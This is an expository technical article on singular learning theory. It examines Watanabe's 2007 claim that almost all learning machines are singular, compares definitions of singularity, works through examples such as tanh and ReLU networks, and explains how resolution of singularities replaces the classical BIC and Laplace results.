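# Watanabe's thesis that almost all learning machines are singular

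## What Watanabe claimed in 2007, and the statistics it was aimed at

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that deals with models, including neural networks, for which the usual large-sample theory fails. Its founder, Sumio Watanabe, now professor emeritus at the Institute of Science Tokyo, stated its premise in the title of a short conference paper, "Almost All Learning Machines are Singular". By "learning machine", Watanabe means a statistical model with adjustable parameters that are fitted to data. Roughly, a learning machine is singular if, at some parameter settings, a small change in some direction has no first-order effect on the probabilities the model assigns. Textbook theory assumes that no such direction exists. If the premise is right, the textbook formulas for estimation error, uncertainty and model choice are not generally justified for the models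 that machine learning relies on most.

Watanabe (2007) presented the claim in *Almost All Learning Machines are Singular* at the IEEE Symposium on Foundations of Computational Intelligence in Honolulu that April (proceedings, pp. 383–388). The paper targeted results that statisticians had built up over most of the twentieth century.

### Models, likelihood and the Fisher information matrix

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each parameter vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$. For a neural network, $w$ is the list of weights and $x$ is an input-output pair. The data $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent samples from an unknown true distribution $q(x)$. The likelihood of $w$ is the probability density the model gives to the data, $\prod_i p(X_i|w)$, and the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat w$ is the parameter vector that makes it largest.

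A Bayesian keeps the whole range of parameters in play. One starts from a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$, multiplies it by the likelihood and normalises, which gives the posterior distribution:

$$p(w|X^n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i|w), \qquad Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i|w)\,dw.$$

The normalising constant $Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood, the density that the model and prior together assign to the data. Its negative logarithm, $F_n = -\log Z_n$, is the free energy (a name from physics; Watanabe's early papers also use "stochastic complexity"). A Bayesian choosing between two models prefers the one with the lower free energy. One predicts new data by averaging $p(x|w)$ over the posterior. The generalisation error $G_n$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to that averaged prediction, which is the mean, under $q$, of the log ratio of the true density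 to the predicted one. The error is zero only when the predicted density equals $q$.

Classical theory asks two things of a model. It must be identifiable, so that different parameters always give different distributions. And its Fisher information matrix,

$$I_{ij}(w) = \int \frac{\partial \log p(x|w)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p(x|w)}{\partial w_j}\,p(x|w)\,dx,$$

must be positive definite everywhere. For any direction $v$ in parameter space, $v^\top I(w)\,v$ is the mean square of the rate at which $\log p(x|w)$ changes as $w$ moves along $v$. It cannot be negative. If it is zero, the log density has no first-order change along $v$, for essentially any data point, and the matrix is degenerate. A model that meets both demands is regular, a definition that *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) still uses in essentially the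 same form.

A bell curve with known width and unknown mean is regular because its Fisher information is the same positive number wherever the mean lies. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, describe a very small neural network that is not regular. It has one hidden unit, and its output is $y = v\tanh(wx)$ plus noise. When $v = 0$, the hidden unit has no influence on the output, so every value of $w$ gives the same distribution. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $w$ is then zero, which makes a whole row of the Fisher matrix zero.

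### Four results from one quadratic

Take a regular model and suppose that the truth lies inside it, $q(x) = p(x|w_0)$. Write $K(w)$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the model at $w$. It is zero at $w_0$ and positive everywhere else, so its gradient at $w_0$ vanishes, and its matrix of second derivatives there equals the Fisher information matrix, as Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, notes. A Taylor expansion then gives

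$$K(w) \approx \tfrac12 (w-w_0)^\top I(w_0)\,(w-w_0).$$

The parameters that are nearly as good as $w_0$ fill a small ellipsoid around it. The log likelihood of $n$ data points has the same shape, turned upside down and $n$ times as steep:

$$\sum_i \log p(X_i|w) \approx \sum_i \log p(X_i|\hat w) - \tfrac{n}{2}(w-\hat w)^\top I(w_0)\,(w-\hat w).$$

The location of the peak $\hat w$ depends on the slope of the log likelihood at $w_0$, which is a sum of $n$ independent random terms with mean zero and covariance $I(w_0)$. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to normal. Dividing the slope by the curvature $nI(w_0)$ gives the approximate displacement of $\hat w$ from $w_0$, so $\hat w$ is approximately normal around $w_0$ with covariance $I(w_0)^{-1}/n$. By the Cramér–Rao theorem, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance.

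Exponentiating the quadratic gives the posterior as a normal density centred on $\hat w$, with the same covariance $I(w_0)^{-1}/n$. The prior drops out because it hardly varies over so small a region. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) describes its general form, which centres a Gaussian on a peak of the posterior and takes the covariance from the inverse of the second-derivative matrix.

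Integrating that Gaussian gives the free energy. The integral is

$$\int e^{-\frac n2 u^\top I(w_0) u}\,du = \left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det I(w_0)}},$$

and its negative logarithm is $\frac d2 \log n$ plus terms that do not grow with $n$. Hence

$$F_n \approx -\sum_i \log p(X_i|\hat w) + \frac d2 \log n.$$

The right-hand side is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Geometrically, the penalty reflects the shrinking volume of the posterior. The posterior's width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in each of $d$ directions, so the share of the prior's volume it occupies shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$.

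The expected generalisation error equals the expected increase in free energy from one more data point, minus the entropy of the true distribution. With that extra point, the penalty $\frac d2 \log n$ grows by $\frac d2[\log(n+1) - \log n]$, which is about $d/(2n)$. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, gives both limits, $\frac d2 \log n$ for the free energy and $d/(2n)$ for the error, and says they were proved between 1920 and 1940.

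So a regular model with 100 parameters and 10,000 data points has a penalty of about 460 in natural-log units and an expected error of 0.005. Doubling the number of parameters doubles both. To this order, both depend on the model's architecture only through its number of parameters.

Every step used the inverse or the determinant of $I(w_0)$. If one eigenvalue is zero, the covariance $I(w_0)^{-1}/n$ does not exist and the formula for the Gaussian integral divides by zero. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) explicitly states the assumption that the matrix is invertible and lists deep neural networks, mixtures and factor analysis among the models that violate it. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), the other standard score for choosing between models, has the same problem. Amari and his co-authors trace AIC, BIC and the related minimum description length criterion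 to the normality of the maximum likelihood estimate.

### The abstract of 2007

Watanabe makes four assertions in the abstract. The first defines a learning machine as singular if its Fisher information matrix is singular, that is, if the matrix has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse. This definition does not mention identifiability or specify where in parameter space the matrix must be singular. By December 2007, in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe was using a wider definition, under which a model is also singular if the map from parameters to distributions is not one-to-one.

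Then comes the claim of the title, with eight classes of model as examples:

- layered neural networks;
- normal mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell curves;
- binomial mixtures, the same construction for counts of successes;
- Bayes networks, which link variables by a directed graph of dependencies;
- hidden Markov models, where an unseen state moves step by step and emits the data;
- Boltzmann machines, networks of units that switch on and off at random;
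- stochastic context-free grammars, sets of rewriting rules with probabilities attached;
- reduced rank regressions, which are linear regressions with a coefficient matrix of limited rank.

"Almost all" refers to learning machines "used in information processing", meaning the models people build. Watanabe supports the claim with examples in the paper's abstract.

Watanabe's strongest claim is that in a singular machine, no quadratic form of the parameter approximates the likelihood function, and neither the maximum likelihood estimate nor the posterior converges to a normal distribution, even as the number of training samples goes to infinity. The failure with infinite data matters because statisticians usually expect a failed approximation to improve as the sample grows. Watanabe concludes that conventional statistical learning theory does not hold for these machines.

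This claim is too strong without conditions, though. Amari and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that the classical results remain valid when the true distribution is at a regular point, far enough from any singular one. This can be the case for a network with one hidden unit if the data really need that unit. The classical results fail when the true distribution is simpler than the model allows for, or nearly so. Amari and colleagues add that even when the true distribution is at a regular point, singular points can slow down training while the parameters are still moving toward it.

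BIC does not necessarily choose the wrong model when the candidates are singular, even though it is not a valid estimate of their free energy. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) repeats the usual view that AIC and BIC assume regular models and are not valid for singular ones. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) treats factor analysis, a singular model that explains correlations between observed variables by a few hidden factors. It proves that, under explicit assumptions and given enough data, BIC selects the smallest of the best-fitting model classes, which need not be the one with the lowest free energy.

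At the end of the abstract, Watanabe proposes to rebuild the theory on a standard form of the likelihood function. Resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, allows a change of coordinates that puts the function in this form.

### How much of this was new

Little of the diagnosis was new. According to Amari and colleagues, Harold Hotelling and Hermann Weyl had remarked in 1939 on the strange behaviour of likelihoods in Gaussian mixtures, and John Hartigan analysed it in 1985. For neural networks, they credit Hagiwara, Toda and Usui, who in 1993 used AIC to choose the size of a network, found that it worked badly, and identified the model's singular structure as the reason. In 1997 Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat described the geometry. If all the parameters that give the same distribution are merged into a single point, the singularity typically becomes the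 tip of a cone. Amari's own group worked mostly on the dynamics of learning, and showed that training stalls on plateaus near singular points.

According to the same survey, Watanabe was the first to study the effect of singularities on Bayesian inference. Eight years before the Honolulu paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999) proved the central theorem, that the free energy of a non-regular model grows like $\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$, where the rational number $\lambda$ takes the place of $d/2$ and $m$ is a whole number. Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* set out the proof for a wide class of models and showed that $\lambda$ never exceeds $d/2$. Both papers already used resolution of singularities as the method of calculation.

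Watanabe had already made the claim in 2000, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, which says that "almost all learning machines" have singular Fisher metrics and names neural networks, Gaussian mixtures and Boltzmann machines. The same paper warns about quadratic approximations and the failure of normality. Two years later, Watanabe and Amari studied the harder case in which the true parameter is close to a singularity but not on it. In May 2006, eleven months before Honolulu, Watanabe's note on singularities in learning theory listed eight model classes. The 2007 list is the same except that it replaces spin systems with reduced rank regression.

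Watanabe presents the mathematical foundation, a standard form for the likelihood function, as new in 2007. The 1999 and 2000 papers had applied resolution to $K(w)$, which is an average over all possible data, whereas the likelihood fluctuates with the particular sample. This advance matters because estimation and model choice always start from one sample. But Watanabe had already stated a theorem about the fluctuating free energy in the 2006 note, citing for its proof a book he had published in Japanese that year. The Honolulu paper therefore looks mainly like a compact statement, with an easily cited title, of a programme that was already well advanced.

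Watanabe (2009) treated the programme at full length in the book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, whose introduction describes singular models as both non-identifiable and lacking a positive definite Fisher matrix. In the 2012 paper on the widely applicable criterion, Watanabe added a reason for the pattern in the list, writing that a model designed to extract hidden structure from random data "naturally becomes singular".

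Watanabe has since built that reason into the claim. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, cites the 2007 paper for the statement that almost all models "which extract hidden structures or hierarchical inferences" are non-identifiable and singular. This is narrower than the 2007 title and easier to defend. Ordinary linear regression with non-redundant inputs learns from data and is regular, so it counts against the title read literally but not against the 2022 wording. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, nevertheless repeats that almost all learning machines are singular and adds "and that's good", a phrase from the title of a paper by Susan Wei, Daniel Murfet and colleagues. The reason it gives is that singularities lower the free energy and the generalisation error of a Bayesian learner.

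## What makes a model singular, and in what sense almost all are

Watanabe has used at least three definitions of "singular", and they disagree about some very simple models.

Watanabe's 2007 definition requires only that the Fisher matrix be singular and does not specify at which parameters. One parameter where the matrix is singular must be enough, because normal mixtures are among the abstract's examples, and their Fisher matrix is invertible at most parameters.

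*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition from Watanabe's 2009 book, under which a model is "strictly singular" if it fails either classical requirement, identifiability or a positive definite Fisher matrix. The word "strictly" excludes regular models, which Watanabe treats as special cases of singular ones, for instance on the web page *singular learning theory*.

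In the 2022 review, Watanabe's definition also depends on the true distribution $q$. Let $L(w) = -\int q(x)\log p(x|w)\,dx$ be the average log loss. He calls $q$ regular for the model if exactly one parameter minimises $L$ and the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ is positive definite at that parameter, and singular otherwise. The same model can therefore be regular for some true distributions and singular for others, whereas the 2007 and 2009 definitions depend only on the model.

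*A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2009) mixes the two approaches. It requires a regular model to have a positive definite matrix at every parameter, but defines a singular model as one whose matrix has zero determinant at the true parameter. A model whose matrix is degenerate only at other parameters is therefore neither regular nor singular.

### Small models that separate the definitions

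Suppose the data are normal with identity covariance and a mean $\mu(w)$ that depends on the parameters $w$. The Fisher matrix is then $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $\mu$. With a single parameter, this is the squared speed at which the mean moves as the parameter changes.

Let the mean be $(\cos w, \sin w)$, with $w$ running from 0 up to $4\pi$, so that the mean goes twice round the circle. It always moves at speed 1 as $w$ increases, so the Fisher information is 1 everywhere. But $w$ and $w+2\pi$ give the same distribution, so the model is not identifiable.

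Now let the mean be $w^3$. Different values of $w$ give different means, so the model is identifiable, but its Fisher information, $(3w^2)^2 = 9w^4$, is zero at $w=0$. Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues (2000) analyse identifiable models of this kind in *Likelihood-based inference with singular information matrix*. Their general result implies that if the true $w$ is 0, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/6}$. This can also be checked directly, because the estimate of $w$ is the cube root of the sample mean, which has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$.

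Shirodkar (2026) proves in *Dead Directions* that if $K$ vanishes like $t^{2k}$ as a path approaches a true parameter along a degenerate direction, the Fisher information in that direction vanishes like $t^{2(k-1)}$. Here $K = w^6/2$, so $k=3$ and the Fisher information vanishes like $t^4$.

In a linear regression with a duplicated column, $y = w_1x + w_2x$ plus noise, only the sum $w_1+w_2$ affects the data. The Fisher matrix is $\mathbb E[x^2]$ times a two-by-two matrix of ones, so its determinant is zero at every parameter.

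| Model | 2007 definition | 2009 definition | 2022 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean $(\cos w,\sin w)$, two turns | regular | singular | singular for every truth |
| Mean $w^3$ | singular | singular | singular only if the true mean is 0 |
| Regression with a duplicated column | singular | singular | singular for every truth |
| Regression with linearly independent columns | regular | regular | regular for every truth |

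The 2022 definition also differs from the others when the truth lies outside the model, because the second derivatives of $L$ then need not equal the Fisher matrix. For example, if a normal model has mean $w^2$ and the true mean is $-1$, the best parameter is $w=0$, where the Fisher information $4w^2$ is zero. But up to a constant, $L$ is $\frac12(w^2+1)^2$, whose second derivative at zero is 2, so the truth is regular for the model under the 2022 definition.

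Each singular model in the table is easy to make regular. One can restrict $w$ to a single turn of the circle, use the mean itself as the parameter instead of its cube root, or replace $w_1$ and $w_2$ by their sum. Changing the parameter can also change the prior. For example, a smooth prior on $w$ becomes a prior on $w^3$ with infinite density at zero. Neural networks are harder to make regular, so Watanabe's thesis is about more than careless parametrisation.

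### One hidden unit, worked in full

Return to the tanh network with one hidden unit, now written $y = a\tanh(bx)$ plus standard normal noise. The derivative of $\log p(y|x,a,b)$ with respect to a parameter is the noise term times the derivative of the network's output. The two output derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = \tanh(bx), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = a\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx).$$

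The noise has mean zero and variance one, so

$$I(a,b) = \mathbb E_x\begin{pmatrix}\tanh^2(bx) & a\,x\tanh(bx)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx)\\ a\,x\tanh(bx)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx) & a^2x^2\,\mathrm{sech}^4(bx)\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a direction $(s,t)$ in the parameter plane, the quadratic form of this matrix is

$$\mathbb E_x\big[(s\tanh(bx) + t\,a\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx))^2\big].$$

It is zero only if the expression inside the square is zero for almost every input. So the matrix is singular exactly when the two derivatives, as functions of $x$, are proportional or one of them is zero.

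The derivative with respect to $b$ is zero if $a=0$, and the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero if $b=0$. If neither parameter is zero, the ratio of $\tanh(bx)$ to $x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx)$ is $\sinh(2bx)/(2x)$, which changes as $|x|$ grows, so the derivatives are not proportional provided the inputs take at least two different non-zero absolute values. The matrix is therefore degenerate exactly where $ab=0$.

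Suppose now that $y$ does not really depend on $x$, so that the true function is zero. The set of true parameters $W_0$ is the same set, $ab=0$, which consists of two crossing lines:

```
                 b
                 |
                 |  a = 0: the hidden unit has no
                 |         effect on the output
                 |
   --------------+-------------- a
                 |
                 |  b = 0 (horizontal line): the
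                 |         hidden unit computes tanh(0) = 0
                 |
```

Away from the crossing, the geometry resembles that of the duplicated column. Near a point $(a_0,0)$ with $a_0\neq 0$, the divergence $K$ is about $\frac12 a_0^2\,\mathbb E[x^2]\,b^2$, which is quadratic in $b$ and flat in the direction of $a$. Near the crossing, $K$ is about $\frac12\mathbb E[x^2]\,a^2b^2$. All its second derivatives vanish at the origin, so no quadratic approximates it there.

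No change of parameters removes this singularity. A regular two-parameter model traces out a smooth surface of functions, with a two-dimensional tangent plane at each point. At the zero function, the tangent plane would have to contain $\tanh(bx)$ for every value of $b$, since each of these is the direction in which the function moves as $a$ leaves zero, but these functions span infinitely many dimensions. Amari and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a picture in which merging all the parameters on the cross into one point leaves two pieces that touch only at that point.

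If the true function is not zero, there are two true parameters, $(a_0,b_0)$ and $(-a_0,-b_0)$, because tanh is odd. The Fisher matrix is positive definite at both, but under a strict reading of the 2022 definition, having two true parameters makes the truth singular. This ambiguity is harmless, like the one on the circle, and restricting $b$ to positive values removes it.

A network with more hidden units can degenerate in more ways. In a network $\sum_i v_i\tanh(w_i\cdot x)$, Amari and colleagues find degeneracy wherever a unit has a zero output weight or all-zero input weights, or two units have equal or opposite input weights. If the input weights are equal, only the sum of the two units' output weights affects the output. Biases aside, the literature they cite shows that there are no other cases. The larger network can therefore represent every smaller one with continuous families of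 parameters.

### ReLU networks degenerate almost everywhere

Replace tanh by the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, a standard choice in deep networks. For any $c>0$, multiplying $b$ by $c$ and dividing $a$ by $c$ leaves $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ unchanged. For positive $b$ the function is just $ab\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with derivatives $b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. These are always proportional, so

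$$I(a,b) = \mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2]\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det I(a,b) = 0.$$

The same happens for negative $b$, with $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ in place of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. At $b=0$ the derivative with respect to $b$ does not exist unless $a=0$. So the ReLU unit is degenerate at every parameter where $b$ is not zero, including those where the hidden unit is needed to fit the data, whereas the tanh unit is degenerate only on two lines. If the true function is non-zero, the true parameters form a smooth curve on which $ab$ is constant.

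Murfet and colleagues prove the general version. Pick any hidden neuron in a feedforward ReLU network, with incoming weights $w_k$, bias $\beta$ and outgoing weights $u_i$. Then

$$\sum_k w_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_k} + \beta\frac{\partial f}{\partial \beta} - \sum_i u_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i} = 0$$

for every input that does not lie exactly on the boundary where some neuron switches on. This equation is the rescaling symmetry in differential form. If at least one hidden neuron has a non-zero incoming weight or bias, the equation is a genuine linear dependence among the derivatives, and the Fisher matrix is degenerate. At a true parameter, the second-derivative matrix of $K$ is degenerate as well. It follows that the Laplace approximation is never valid at a true parameter of such a network.

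The lemma shows that almost every ReLU network parameter is singular, but rescaling by itself is a mild defect. In the example with positive $b$, replacing the two parameters with their product $ab$ gives a regular model. Murfet and colleagues stress that rescaling is only one source of degeneracy in these networks. Others include dead and duplicated neurons, which fixing the scale does not remove.

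ReLU can also violate Watanabe's assumption that $K$ is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near each point. Murfet and colleagues give a counterexample in which the only parameter is the bias of a single ReLU. With inputs uniform on an interval around zero, $K$ has two continuous derivatives in the bias but not three. So although ReLU networks are singular, they do not necessarily satisfy the hypotheses of Watanabe's theorems.

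Interpretability researchers often use "singular" more loosely. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use it to mean that many parameter vectors implement the same function. They give the example of ReLU scaling to argue that the size of an individual weight is not always meaningful. This sense is close to plain non-identifiability and would include the harmless circle.

### The same mechanism in other models

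Hidden parts of a model can become redundant in much the same way outside neural networks. Consider a mixture of two normal densities of unit variance,

$$p(x) = v\,\psi(x-\mu_1) + (1-v)\,\psi(x-\mu_2),$$

where $\psi$ is the standard normal density. If $v=0$, the first component is absent and $\mu_1$ has no effect. If $v=1$, the same holds for $\mu_2$. If $\mu_1=\mu_2$, the components coincide and $v$ has no effect. Amari and colleagues accordingly write the critical set as $v(1-v)(\mu_1-\mu_2)=0$. A single normal density with mean $\mu_0$ corresponds to three connected lines in the parameter space: one with $\mu_1=\mu_2=\mu_0$ and any $v$, and two with one component absent and its mean free.

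They also calculate how the density changes when one component splits slightly into two. If the overall mean stays fixed, the change is proportional to $v(1-v)u^2$, where $u$ is the gap between the two centres. The change has no first-order term in $u$, so the data carry little information about a small gap.

Reduced rank regression has the form $y = BAx$ plus noise, where $A$ maps the inputs to $H$ hidden numbers and $B$ maps those to the outputs. Only the product $BA$ affects the data. For any invertible $H\times H$ matrix $G$, the pair $BG^{-1}$ and $GA$ gives the same product, so the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every parameter, as with ReLU. Whether the set of true parameters crosses itself depends on the true distribution. Murfet and colleagues work through a case with square, invertible $B$, in which the true parameters form a smooth surface of dimension $H^2$. They call such a case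 minimally singular, meaning that in suitable local coordinates $K$ is a sum of squares in fewer than $d$ variables. With one input, one output, $H=1$ and a true coefficient of zero, the true parameters satisfy $ab=0$ and form the same cross as in the tanh network.

In a hidden Markov model, the redundant part can be a state. Suppose there are two states, which emit normal values with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and unit variance. The chain starts in state 1, moves to state 2 with probability $s$ at each step, and moves back with probability $t$. Each data point is a whole sequence of emissions. If the true emissions are independent with mean $\mu_0$, then one state would have been enough, and two families of parameters fit perfectly:

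- both means equal $\mu_0$, so that $s$ and $t$ have no effect;
- $s=0$ and $\mu_1=\mu_0$, so that the chain never enters state 2, and $\mu_2$ and $t$ have no effect.

Each family is a two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional parameter space. They meet along the line where $s=0$ and both means equal $\mu_0$.

Models without such hidden parts are often regular. For linear regression with unit noise, the Fisher matrix is $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, which does not depend on the parameters and is positive definite unless some input variable is a linear combination of the others. Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, is regular under the same condition, because its Fisher matrix only multiplies each $xx^\top$ by a positive weight. A normal density with unknown mean and positive variance is regular too.

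### What "almost all" can mean

In Watanabe's title, "almost all" refers to the kinds of model in use. It cannot have its usual mathematical meaning, everything outside a set of measure zero, because there is no standard measure on the collection of possible learning machines. Whether the claim holds depends on what one counts. It looks right if one counts the model families in a machine learning textbook, but it might fail if one counts the models that analysts fit in a day, because linear and logistic regression are so common.

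"Almost all" in the title refers to learning machines, not to their parameters, and a singular model can have almost no degenerate parameters. If the Fisher matrix depends analytically on the parameters, then so does its determinant, and an analytic function on a connected region is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. The determinant is zero everywhere for reduced rank regression, but only on a set of volume zero for the tanh network, so a random draw of the network's weights lands on a degenerate parameter with probability zero.

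The singular set matters even though it has no volume. If someone tries a network with ten hidden units when eight would do, the best parameters lie on that set. A Bayesian might object that a smooth prior on the tanh network's weights gives zero probability to the truth lying on the cross. That objection takes the prior literally as a belief about where data come from, a view Watanabe explicitly rejects in the 2022 review. He treats a model and its prior as only candidates that a person made up, either of which may have too many or too few parameters for the unknown process.

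Watanabe's *singular learning theory* page makes the stronger claim that most eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are zero in deep learning. This does not follow from the 2007 definition, which requires only one zero eigenvalue. Zero eigenvalues are also hard to distinguish numerically from tiny ones. Shirodkar separates degenerate directions from "sloppy" ones, in which the Fisher information is very small but positive.

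### Networks that are identifiable almost everywhere

*Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) proves a theorem that may seem to contradict Watanabe. It concerns multilayer perceptrons, the standard fully connected networks, whose activation function is a polynomial. For a generic polynomial of high enough degree, almost every function the network can compute comes from only finitely many parameter settings. "Generic" means here that the exceptions satisfy some fixed set of polynomial equations, whereas "almost all" in the title of Watanabe's 2007 paper has no such precise meaning. The theorem requires more than one neuron in every layer before the output. The proof also needs an enormous degree, though Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn expect a much lower one to be enough.

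A network with one hidden unit shows why a generic polynomial activation helps, although the theorem excludes networks this narrow. With the activation $z^2$, the output is $ab^2x^2$, so $a$ and $b$ can vary without changing the function as long as $ab^2$ stays fixed. With the activation $z^2+z^3$, the output is $ab^2x^2 + ab^3x^3$. If the function is not zero, the ratio of the coefficients gives $b$, and then either coefficient gives $a$. The full proof extends this idea to deep networks. It starts from a polynomial with very few terms and treats parts of the output as networks with a single-power activation, whose symmetries were already known to be permutations and rescalings of the neurons in a layer. Different powers impose different equations on the rescalings, and only finitely many rescalings satisfy all of them.

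But the small example still has the cross, where $ab=0$ and every parameter gives the zero function. Shahverdi and colleagues also prove more generally that if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. Switching off one neuron with 100 inputs therefore creates a family of equivalent parameters with at least 100 dimensions. These families are among the exceptions that "almost every function" leaves out, so the theorem rules out degeneracy at typical parameters, while the thesis requires it only at special ones. The theorem does not cover ReLU, where the rescaling symmetry gives every non-trivial parameter a continuous family of equivalents. For tanh, Shahverdi and colleagues cite an earlier identifiability proof by Charles Fefferman.

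Shahverdi and colleagues use "singular" in another sense. They study the set of functions that a network can compute, and call a function singular if the set is not smooth there, for instance at an edge, a cusp or a self-intersection. Watanabe's singularities are in the space of parameters. Shahverdi and colleagues call the two notions "different and incomparable", and two examples show that neither implies the other. The model with mean $w^3$ has a degenerate parameter, but its possible means fill a straight line, which is smooth. Conversely, the mean $(\sin w, \sin 2w)$ traces a figure of eight as $w$ goes from 0 to $2\pi$. The curve crosses itself at the origin, but its speed is never zero, so the Fisher information never degenerates. The zero function of the tanh network is singular in both senses.

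The paper's results on convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter along the input, limit the thesis more than its theorem on perceptrons does. For generic polynomial activations of high degree that vanish at zero, Shahverdi and colleagues prove that the derivatives with respect to the filter weights are linearly independent at every parameter that does not give the zero function. Such a network is singular under the 2007 definition, but only because of the zero function. Any other function it can compute comes from only finitely many parameter settings, as on the circle. These networks have a single channel, or one filter per layer. Convolutional networks used in practice have several, and switching off a channel, like switching off a neuron in a perceptron, lets its filter vary without changing the function.

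## Why the usual large-sample results fail, and what replaces them

The classical formulas treat $K(w)$ as a quadratic around a single best parameter. For the tanh network $y=a\tanh(bx)$, when the true function is zero, $K$ is zero on the two lines $a=0$ and $b=0$ and is about $\frac12\mathbb E[x^2]\,a^2b^2$ near the point where they cross. The parameters with small $K$ therefore fill a thin cross instead of an ellipse.

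The Laplace approximation to $\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$ divides by a determinant that is zero at every true parameter of this network, so it gives infinity. The integral itself is finite but shrinks more slowly than $n^{-d/2}$, the rate for a regular model.

Noise in the data adds a further difficulty. Let $K_n(w)$ be the sample average of $\log q(X_i)/p(X_i|w)$, whose mean is $K(w)$. Watanabe writes

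$$K_n(w) = K(w) - \sqrt{K(w)/n}\;\xi_n(w),$$

where $\xi_n$ is a random function with mean zero. Away from $W_0$ it converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal. On $W_0$ its definition is zero divided by zero. In a regular model the quadratic approximation gets round this, but here there is no quadratic to use.

*Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) plots the posterior of this tanh network. Even when the true $ab$ is not zero, the posterior is still far from normal at $n=5{,}000$, although it eventually becomes normal around such a true parameter as $n$ grows.

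### Coordinates in which K is a product of powers

Hironaka's theorem deals with both difficulties by changing coordinates. For any analytic $K\ge 0$, there is a map $w=g(u)$ from a new space, covered by finitely many coordinate patches, such that in each patch

$$K(g(u)) = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad \varphi(g(u))\,|g'(u)| = b(u)\,|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|.$$

The $k_j$ and $h_j$ are non-negative integers, $b(u)$ is positive, and $|g'(u)|$ is the factor by which the map scales volume. In these coordinates $\xi_n$ is also well defined on $W_0$, because the powers of $u$ that made it zero over zero cancel.

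The basic step is called a blow-up. In the regular case $K=a^2+b^2$, substituting $a=u$, $b=uv$ gives $K=u^2(1+v^2)$ and $da\,db=|u|\,du\,dv$. A further change of coordinates absorbs the positive factor $1+v^2$, leaving a pure power of $u$. The point $a=b=0$ becomes the line $u=0$, with each value of $v$ corresponding to one direction of approach.

The learning coefficient and its multiplicity come from the exponents:

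$$\lambda = \min_{\text{patches}}\,\min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}, \qquad m = \text{the largest number of } j \text{ in one patch that attain } \lambda.$$

A coordinate with $k_j=0$ counts as infinite. Different resolutions of the same $K$ give the same $\lambda$ and $m$.

In the blow-up above, $u$ has $k=1$ and $h=1$, so $\lambda=1$, which equals $d/2$ as expected. The tanh network with a true function of zero needs no blow-up because its $K$ is already $a^2b^2$ times a positive function. If the prior is positive at $a=b=0$, both coordinates have $k=1$ and $h=0$. So $\lambda=\frac12$, and $m=2$ because both coordinates attain the minimum. The model with mean $w^3$ and true mean 0 has $K=w^6/2$, so $\lambda=\frac16$, compared with $\frac12$ for a regular one-parameter model.

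Finding a resolution is much harder for larger models. According to Wei and Lau, the known algorithms require far more computing power than is available, except in special cases.

### The same numbers as a volume

Let $V(t)$ be the prior probability of the parameters with $K(w)<t$. As $t$ goes to zero,

$$V(t) \approx c\,t^{\lambda}(-\log t)^{m-1}.$$

A small $\lambda$ means a large share of the prior lies on parameters that are almost as good as the true ones. For $K=a^2b^2$ and a uniform prior on the square from $-1$ to $1$, the area with $K<t$ is $4\sqrt t\,(1-\tfrac12\log t)$. At $t=0.0001$, this is 5.6% of the square. For $K=a^2+b^2$, the same region is a disc that covers 0.008% of the square, about 700 times less.

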